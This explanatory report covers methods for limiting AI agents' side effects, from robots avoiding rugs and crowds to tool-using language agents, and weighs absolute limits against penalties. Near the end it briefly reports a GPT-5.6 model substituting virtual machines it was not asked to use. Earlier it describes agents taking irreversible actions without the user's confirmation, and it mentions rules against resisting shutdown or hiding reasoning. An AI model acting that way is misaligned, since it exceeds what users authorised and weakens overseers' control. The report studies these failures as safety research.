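The robot should ask about the carpet. It can choose this question without estimating how likely the user is to agree, which is useful in an unfamiliar home. In a simulated navigation task, Zhang and colleagues' method found the best question much faster than a more exhaustive search did, and its questions were better than those from the best heuristic known at the time. With their later method, described in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the agent asks as few questions as possible until it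 either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

Both methods deal with gaps in the agent's instructions. The 2018 paper assumes that the robot has a complete model of what its actions do and lacks only the user's preferences. A robot whose model includes the carpet but not the dirt would cross the carpet without asking the user.

### Learning from feedback

An agent can also learn about side effects after people start using it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, keep the agent's original model for its task and add a second one that predicts a penalty for side effects. The agent collects feedback, learns to predict the penalty in similar situations, and plans again. The feedback can take several forms:

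| Source | What the agent learns about the rug |
|---|---|
| Penalty signal | How much the user minds the dirt |
| Approval | Whether the user accepts the proposed push |
| Correction | Which push the user would prefer instead |
| Demonstration | A route the user considers acceptable |
| Exploration | What penalty follows when the robot tries a push |

These sources can leave different gaps in what the agent learns. For example, a demonstration that avoids the rug doesn't show whether the user meant to protect it or happened to walk round it. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that how well the method works depends partly on such biases in how the agent collects feedback.

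The task keeps priority, but the designer sets the slack, which is the most task value the agent may give up to reduce side effects. If the fastest route takes 20 seconds and the slack is 10 seconds, the robot can take a 28-second route around the rug but not a 60-second one. An earlier version of the method, in Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), reduced side effects in three test domains.

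The method is for tolerable side effects that appear immediately after an action. Feedback that arrives after the damage is acceptable when a robot dirties a rug, but not when a car runs someone over. The agent's description of the world must also be detailed enough for it to learn from the feedback. If a robot can't tell rug from floor, then after being penalized for dirtying a rug, it will avoid some places needlessly and still dirty other rugs.

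### Changing the room instead of the robot

A person can prevent a side effect by changing the agent's surroundings, for example by rolling up the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The agent shares sample routes from its plan with a helper, who estimates the side effects and makes small changes to the surroundings that don't stop the agent from doing its task. The agent then replans for the new layout without needing to represent the side effect.

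Changing the environment is the only one of these remedies that works when the agent's model cannot represent the effect and nobody can change the model. It can also remove side effects that the agent could not otherwise avoid, for example if the rug covers the only way through. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports fewer side effects in tests, with the agent still able to complete its task as well as before. Companies already change buildings to suit their machines. Amazon, for instance, covered warehouse skylights to reduce glare for its robots.

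The approach depends on how much trouble users will tolerate. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this tolerance as varying between users, and cite a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein in which people were generally willing to make minor changes to their surroundings to reduce side effects. That is encouraging for household robots, though people may not keep doing what they say they would. The approach does not suit cars on public streets, because nobody can rearrange a street for each car that passes.

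### Planning with several models

An agent that is unsure which model of the world is right can keep several and check its plans against those that predict harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the probability that an action will cause harm when the true hypothesis about the world is unknown. They propose searching for a hypothesis that is both cautious and plausible, and rejecting the action if that hypothesis predicts too much risk.

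The idea rests on a fact about Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Misleading evidence can make the true hypothesis look unlikely, but it rarely makes it look very unlikely. If the evidence comes from the true hypothesis, the chance that its probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. So if the true hypothesis started with a probability of at least p, then with a confidence of at least 1 − δ

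true risk of action a ≤ the highest risk of a under any hypothesis whose present probability is at least δ · p

Suppose a car has hit someone, and its software initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the person is beside the car and 50 per cent to the hypothesis that the person is underneath it. With δ at 5 per cent, the software must consider any hypothesis with a probability of at least 2.5 per cent. After the sensor readings, the probabilities are 90 per cent for beside and 10 per cent for underneath. Pulling over has a 1 per cent chance of injuring a person beside the car and a 99 per cent chance of injuring one underneath.

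| How the software estimates the risk | Risk of pulling over |
|---|---|
| Uses only the most likely hypothesis | 1% |
| Averages over both | 10.8% |
| Uses the most dangerous plausible hypothesis | 99% |

If the risk limit is 5 per cent, only software that relies on its best guess would move the car. The cautious rule keeps the car still until the evidence lowers the probability of "underneath" below 2.5 per cent.

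The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list from the start, so it doesn't solve the original problem. If no hypothesis includes a person under the car, the bound doesn't protect them. The agent must also be able to compute or closely approximate these probabilities, which is hard with a realistic number of hypotheses. A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but also more likely to include a surviving hypothesis that predicts disaster whatever the agent does. Bengio and colleagues present their results as theory and leave open how to turn them into a practical guard.

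More experience doesn't always correct a wrong model either. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that assigns probabilities to several causal models, takes the action that looks best and updates on what it observes. In one of the paper's examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, people breed cobras for the money, and the number of cobras rises. None of the governor's theories can explain this, so he has to change them. In a contrasting example, a fictional tribe performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. Because the tribe has never skipped a day, every sunrise fits its belief.

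Halpern and colleagues call the tribe's situation a steady state, in which the best action under the agent's beliefs produces only evidence that those beliefs can explain. A robot could end up in one by leaving each room before the damage shows. If it stores damp towels in a wooden cupboard and never opens the cupboard again, it will never see the mould and its model will keep predicting none, so somebody else has to check the cupboard.

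### Recording what software tools change

The problem is easier for software agents, because they act by calling a limited number of tools and someone can write down what each tool does. Two studies from October 2026 tried this in different ways.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check whether an agent could undo an action before allowing it. A person writes a record of the tools that change something, and the program searches it for steps that would reverse the proposed call:

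| What the record says about the tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | The writer's confidence in the entry, up to 1 |
| The agent can reverse it while some condition holds | The same, or 0 if the condition doesn't hold now |
| Another tool makes up for part of it | Confidence × (1 − share lost) |
| It uses something up for good or affects something outside the system | 0 |

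A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.8. If an agent can cancel a booking only by paying a fee that the record's writer counts as a loss of 0.3, the booking scores at most 0.7, so POLAR blocks it. The program rebuilds its model of the current state from the database at every turn, which guards against errors in the agent's memory of what it has done.

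Kang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task completion scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. In the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, and one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

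These scores measure finished tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. They also don't show whether the search for recovery steps mattered, since a guard that just blocked more calls might also have helped the weaker models. The method clearly gives a reason for every refusal that a person can inspect. The quality of that reason depends on how good the record is, and Kang and colleagues say that finding recovery steps doesn't prove that recovery would succeed.

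*Small agents should know what their tools do* trains small models to know the effects of their tools. In its simulated office and shop, each tool has a declaration of whether it only computes, reads, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. The declaration also lists which records the tool reads and writes, so a program can replay an agent's calls and detect rule violations without a human judge. The training data combines correct examples from the office with public examples of tool use. The results below are for one model with 4 billion parameters.

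| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar kinds of office task | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Success on office tasks that include new kinds and irrelevant tools | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| Success in the shop, whose tools never appeared in training | 74.4% | 82.6% |
| Irreversible shop actions without the user's confirmation, in 547 tasks | 7 | 24 |

The untrained model had made 94 unconfirmed irreversible calls in 498 familiar office tasks, and training almost eliminated them. But in the shop, the trained model completed more tasks and was less careful. It had learned to ask before using particular tools and didn't reliably do so with new ones. The declarations had not appeared in its training. When the researchers added them to the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names, unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, a drop that may be due to chance.

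A software agent can also be wrong about the current state of the system. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. If the action is a payment, the customer pays twice, even though the agent correctly models what a payment does.

Public records of tool effects are not yet good enough to rely on. A common standard for connecting agents to tools lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are advisory. A census of 98,291 tools, also cited in the paper, found that the labels were widespread but too coarse to show what a call does.

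### Counting unpredicted effects

The value of a proof about a plan depends on how often the real world departs from the model. Laboratory tests can't measure this, because the researchers who build a simulator also decide which effects it includes. Saisubramanian and colleagues started a public repository of side effects from real systems, drawn from news stories, scientific reports and users. The repository can show that a kind of failure occurs, but not how often, because people don't report when systems run without incident.

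Crash statistics include the miles driven without incident. According to Cruise, the October 2023 crash was the first in which one of its driverless cars injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But a count of injuries doesn't measure how often the software predicted wrongly, because a car may misjudge thousands of situations and hurt someone in only one of them.

A better measure would compare what an agent predicts before each action with what happens. The comparison can't rely only on the agent's own sensors and vocabulary, or it would miss the rug and the mould. Software is the easiest place to start, because a separate program can compare every file and database record before and after a task. In the simulated office, the untrained model changed unrelated records in 10 per cent of tasks. A company could compute the same figure for its own systems. In homes, people would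 have to inspect a sample of rooms.

Such a study would have to be large. Even if inspectors found no unpredicted damage in 1,000 household tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. For a robot that does ten tasks a day, that would mean an accident about once a month. The causes would matter as much as the rate. Many cases like the Cruise crash would be a reason to improve sensing and make agents more cautious when a person disappears from view. If most cases resembled the rug, better proofs would help users little until the models were expanded to include such effects.

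## Whether a limit should be absolute or traded against the task

Better models and sensors can make accidents rarer, but almost any useful plan still has some chance of causing damage, so somebody has to decide how much risk the agent may take. They can set a hard constraint, a limit the agent may not break however much the task would gain. Or they can penalize harm, as an impact measure does, by subtracting λ points for each unit of expected damage. The agent then goes ahead if the task is worth more points than the penalty.

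Suppose a household robot has to move a dinner service to another room. Plan A, carrying everything in one trip, is worth 10 points and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the plates. Plan B, making several trips, takes longer, so it is worth 8 points, but it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking them. Doing nothing is worth 0 points and breaks nothing.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Do nothing | Choice |
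|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of breakage | Forbidden | Forbidden | 0 | Do nothing |
| Risk of at most 1% | Forbidden | 8 | 0 | Plan B |
| Price of 20 per breakage | 9 | 7.8 | 0 | Plan A |
| Price of 200 per breakage | 0 | 6 | 0 | Plan B |
| Price of 1,000 per breakage | −40 | −2 | 0 | Do nothing |

With a penalty weight of λ, plan A scores 10 − 0.05λ and plan B scores 8 − 0.01λ. The robot chooses A when λ is below 50, chooses B when λ is between 50 and 800, and does nothing when λ is above 800.

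### The case for absolute limits

A penalty protects the plates only if the robot's estimate of the task's value is roughly right. Suppose a software error multiplies the value of plan A by 100. With a penalty of 200, plan A now scores 990, so the robot carries everything in one trip. Under the 1 per cent cap, it still chooses plan B. Searching through many plans makes such errors worse, as it does with gaps in a world model. Someone who wanted the robot to do damage could also inflate the value, for example by telling it that a life depended on the job.

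A penalty that keeps a robot away from people in one layout may fail in another. Jones and Wray gave their warehouse robot a patrol route and a penalty for entering a cell that a person occupied. In one layout, any penalty above 4 made the robot go round people. In another, where avoiding people made the patrol much longer, the penalty had to be above 8. A designer who tried a penalty of 6 in the first layout would have seen the robot avoid people, but in the second it would have gone straight through the occupied cells. A ban would have kept the robot out of occupied cells in both layouts.

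Absolute limits are also easier to audit. An inspector can search the robot's records for any plan with an estimated risk above 1 per cent. If the robot trades risk against the task, the inspector also has to know what each plan was worth and what the alternatives were. Both audits rely on the robot's own risk estimates, so the clearest limits are bans on particular acts, such as entering a certain room.

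### The case for a price

Driving, cooking and carrying plates all involve some risk, so a ban on any risk would rule them out. The usual alternative is a cap on risk, but somebody has to choose its level. With a cap of 1 per cent, the agent chooses plan B, as it would if a breakage carried a penalty of between 50 and 800 points. Supporters of penalties prefer to state openly how bad they judge a breakage to be.

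A cap also gives the robot no reason to be safer than the cap requires. Suppose plan C is to wrap the plates before making several trips, which reduces the value to 7.9 and the risk to 0.1 per cent. Under the 1 per cent cap, the robot chooses plan B because its value is 0.1 higher. If the robot instead subtracted a penalty for risk from each plan's value, with a weight between about 43 and 7,900, it would choose plan C.

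A cap on risk also stays the same however important the task is. A robot with a 1 per cent limit on the risk of breaking plates would refuse to carry a first-aid kit past the dinner table if the risk was 1.1 per cent.

### Limiting the average

A cap on each decision doesn't limit the total risk, because the risks accumulate, as they do with a δ-shield. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 textbook by Eitan Altman, puts the limit on the expected total instead. It adds a cost C(s, a), such as the expected number of breakages, and a bound d to the usual model:

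maximise E[Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ · C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E is the average over all possible outcomes. Reward and cost are separate, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many points a plate is worth. The duties Svegliato and colleagues gave their simulated car are a constraint of this kind, because they set a tolerance for the expected total penalty.

Suppose the robot moves the dinner service every evening and its designer allows an average of three breakages per 100 evenings. The best policy is to choose between plans A and B by coin toss each evening, which gives an average risk of 3 per cent and an average value of 9. On about half the evenings the robot takes a 5 per cent risk, which a 3 per cent cap on each decision would rule out.

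Programs often solve these problems by converting the bound into a price. They maximise

reward − λ · (cost − d)

and raise λ when the expected cost is above d and lower it when the cost is below. In this example the right value of λ is 50, at which plans A and B score the same. The designer chooses the bound and the algorithm works out the price.

Because the bound covers only the average, it permits rare disasters. Suppose d is £1 of damage a day. A robot that does £1 of damage every day by scuffing the wall meets the bound. So does a robot that usually does no damage but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of starting a £10,000 fire. One such robot would start a fire about every 27 years on average. A million of them would start about 100 fires a day, even though each robot meets the bound.

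A designer can avoid this by limiting the average damage on the worst 1 per cent of days, a measure called conditional value at risk. This average is £1 for the robot that scuffs walls and £100 for the one that starts fires, so a limit of £10 would exclude the second robot. Another option is a separate limit on the chance of a fire. Both limits require good estimates of very rare events, which take an enormous amount of testing, as with fatal crashes.

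### When limits conflict

Absolute limits, like moral principles, can conflict and leave an agent with no permitted plan unless someone ranks them. For example, a robot might have one rule never to damage property and another never to leave a child in danger. If it finds a child locked in a hot car, it will break the window if a strict priority order puts the child first.

Priority orders work best with conditions that a plan either meets or fails. If the top priority is to minimise a quantity, such as the chance of breaking a plate, two plans will almost never tie, so the lower priorities will almost never matter. The robot with the dinner service would do nothing, however much the task was worth. If the top priority is to keep the chance at or below 1 per cent, plan B and doing nothing both pass, and the robot can choose between them based on the value of the task.

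Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints are guaranteed not to conflict only if the agent is the sole cause of change. For example, if a robot is carrying a stack of plates and its grip begins to slip, standing still won't keep the plates safe.

Designers therefore have to decide in advance what happens when no plan satisfies every limit. Agarwal's arm filter, for example, passed on the unfiltered command. Control engineers often add a slack variable, s, which lets the machine break a limit at a cost. For a barrier function, the problem becomes

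choose u and s to minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + p · s², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x) − s

where p is a large number. A solution now exists even when the machine can't meet the original condition. But the filter also gives up a little safety when it doesn't need to. The delivery robot that was 2 metres from a child had to brake at 1 m/s² or harder. With p at 99, it would brake at 0.98. The difference is small, but the limit has become a price.

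### The freezing robot

Crowd navigation is the best-known example of a safety limit stopping a robot from working. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A planner predicts where each pedestrian might be over the next few seconds and keeps the robot's path clear of all those places. The area to avoid around each person grows the further ahead the planner predicts. If its radius grows by half a metre per second, then after three seconds the areas around people standing 3 metres apart in a row touch and leave no gap. Every way forward then counts as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

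Trautman and Krause argued that more precise predictions aren't enough to get a robot through a dense crowd, because there may be no gap wide enough for it even if the planner knows exactly where everyone would otherwise walk. People get through crowds by making room for one another. The researchers' planner therefore predicted the robot's and the pedestrians' movements together, including how each would give way. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, it did about as well as the pedestrians, or better.

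In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman and colleagues tested a later version on a real robot in 488 runs at a busy university cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, it performed about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this version.

A better model of people made the frozen robot both safer and more useful, without making it treat collisions as less serious. The robot's freezing therefore doesn't prove that strict limits make agents useless, as supporters of trading harm against the task might argue. But the better model also weakens any safety guarantee, because the robot now relies on people to step aside, and a toddler or a blind person might not.

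### Adjusting caution after each outcome

Choosing a price in advance is hard when nobody knows how good the agent's predictions are. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust it while the agent works. The designer sets a target for the average loss, where each loss is a number from 0 to 1 that the agent observes after acting. The agent then updates its level of caution:

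λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (loss − target)

The number η sets how fast λ changes. With η at 1 and a target of 0.05, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95 and each step without a loss lowers it by 0.05. One loss therefore takes 19 safe steps to cancel, and λ stays level if the agent has one loss in every 20 steps, which is the target.

Adding up all the changes gives

average loss after t steps = target + (λ(t+1) − λ(1)) / (η · t)

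so the average can stay well above the target only if λ keeps rising. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that it can't, because the agent has a setting, λ_safe, cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within K steps. The K steps allow for delays, such as the time a moving robot needs to change course. Once λ passes λ_safe it can rise by at most K · η more, which gives the guarantee

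average loss ≤ target + ((λ_safe − λ(1)) / η + K) / t

If λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 10, K is 5, η is 1 and the target is 5 per cent, the agent can have at most 20 full losses in the first 100 steps and 515 in the first 10,000.

The proof doesn't require the agent's predictions to be correct, which is useful when nobody can show that the agent's world model is complete. In a simulation of share trading, Lekeufack and colleagues gave an agent predictions that were slightly worse than useless, and the agent still kept its losses within the limit. But someone has to know that a safe enough setting exists, and some tasks may not have one.

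They also tested the method near pedestrians, using a simulated robot that had to cross a busy area filmed by a drone. The planner balanced closeness to the goal against λ times the distance from the nearest predicted pedestrian. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. For comparison, another planner drew regions where people might go and kept out of them, and it enlarged the regions after wrong predictions.

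| Planner | Time to cross | Closest approach to a person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Avoids predicted regions (three learning rates) | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes |
| Adjusts λ, lowest learning rate | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusts λ, three higher learning rates | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | No |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | No |

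With a high enough η, the robot hit nobody and crossed faster than it did with the planner that avoided whole regions. With that planner, the regions sometimes grew so large that no path remained. The robot then froze, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. Real people would probably have gone around it, but these pedestrians were recorded and couldn't react. The comparison comes from one scene with a single start and goal, so it shows how the method behaves but is weak evidence of how often it would prevent collisions elsewhere.

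Conformal decision theory guarantees a long-run average but guarantees nothing about any single decision. In the runs without a collision, the robot's average distance from the nearest person was between 3.6 and 4.0 metres, well above the target, yet at some point in each run it came within 1.3 metres of someone.

The agent must also be able to observe its losses. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which combines the method with control barrier functions, likewise assumes that the agent learns what happened after a delay. A robot that never opens the cupboard where it stored damp towels records no loss, so λ falls and the robot becomes less careful. The agent and everyone near it must also survive the losses, because the rule makes the agent more cautious only after a loss has occurred, even when that loss is someone's death.

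The method suits a factory better. In another simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt and adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at 5 per cent. Across 1,000 runs, it met that target on average and picked items at a high rate, while two standard learning algorithms had more failed grasps than the target. Overman and Bayati extended the approach to language-model agents in 2026, using a designated safe action that the agent always chooses once λ is high enough.

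### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models that favours absolute limits. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

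An agent that may break a rule for a valuable enough task has to judge for itself whether the task qualifies. If it must fail the task rather than break the rule, a person makes that decision. Under an absolute rule, the GPT-5.6 model that could not find three virtual machines would have had to report this instead of substituting others. An agent that can't finish a task within the rule can still complete the harmless parts. But the designer has to specify what state it should leave things in, because a database half moved to a new server may be worse than one the agent never touched.

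Nobody can yet judge how well the rule works, because Microsoft's code is still a draft. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company opened a six-week public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Training a model on such a rule makes it more likely to comply but doesn't make a breach impossible. The draft mentions monitoring, classifiers and deployment controls that operate alongside the rule.

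### Which harms suit which method

People who favour absolute limits accept trade-offs for harms that are small, frequent and easy to repair. Weld and Etzioni wanted some acts ruled out completely, such as handling a gun, but they let a direct order override the agent's duty to tidy up. Jones and Wray treat keeping out of people's way as a courtesy that a robot may set aside when the detour is too long. Scuffed walls, noise and short delays can be traded off in the same way. Banning them all would stop the robot from working, and its owner can see the results and ask it to give these harms more or less weight.

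A limit should be absolute, rather than traded against the task, when nobody can undo the harm or learn from it in time. An agent can't learn by trial and error how much weight to give to killing someone. The same applies to deleting the only copy of a file or disabling an off-switch, and agents can nearly always do their jobs without doing either. Even conformal decision theory needs a safe setting to fall back on.

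Deaths on the road are harder to classify because they are irreversible, yet driving always carries some risk of them. An absolute limit would keep every car parked, while a penalty alone would let a valuable enough journey justify any risk. A designer can combine the two by capping the risk and penalizing whatever risk remains. With a cap of 1 per cent and a penalty of 50 per breakage, the robot with the dinner service would wrap the plates.
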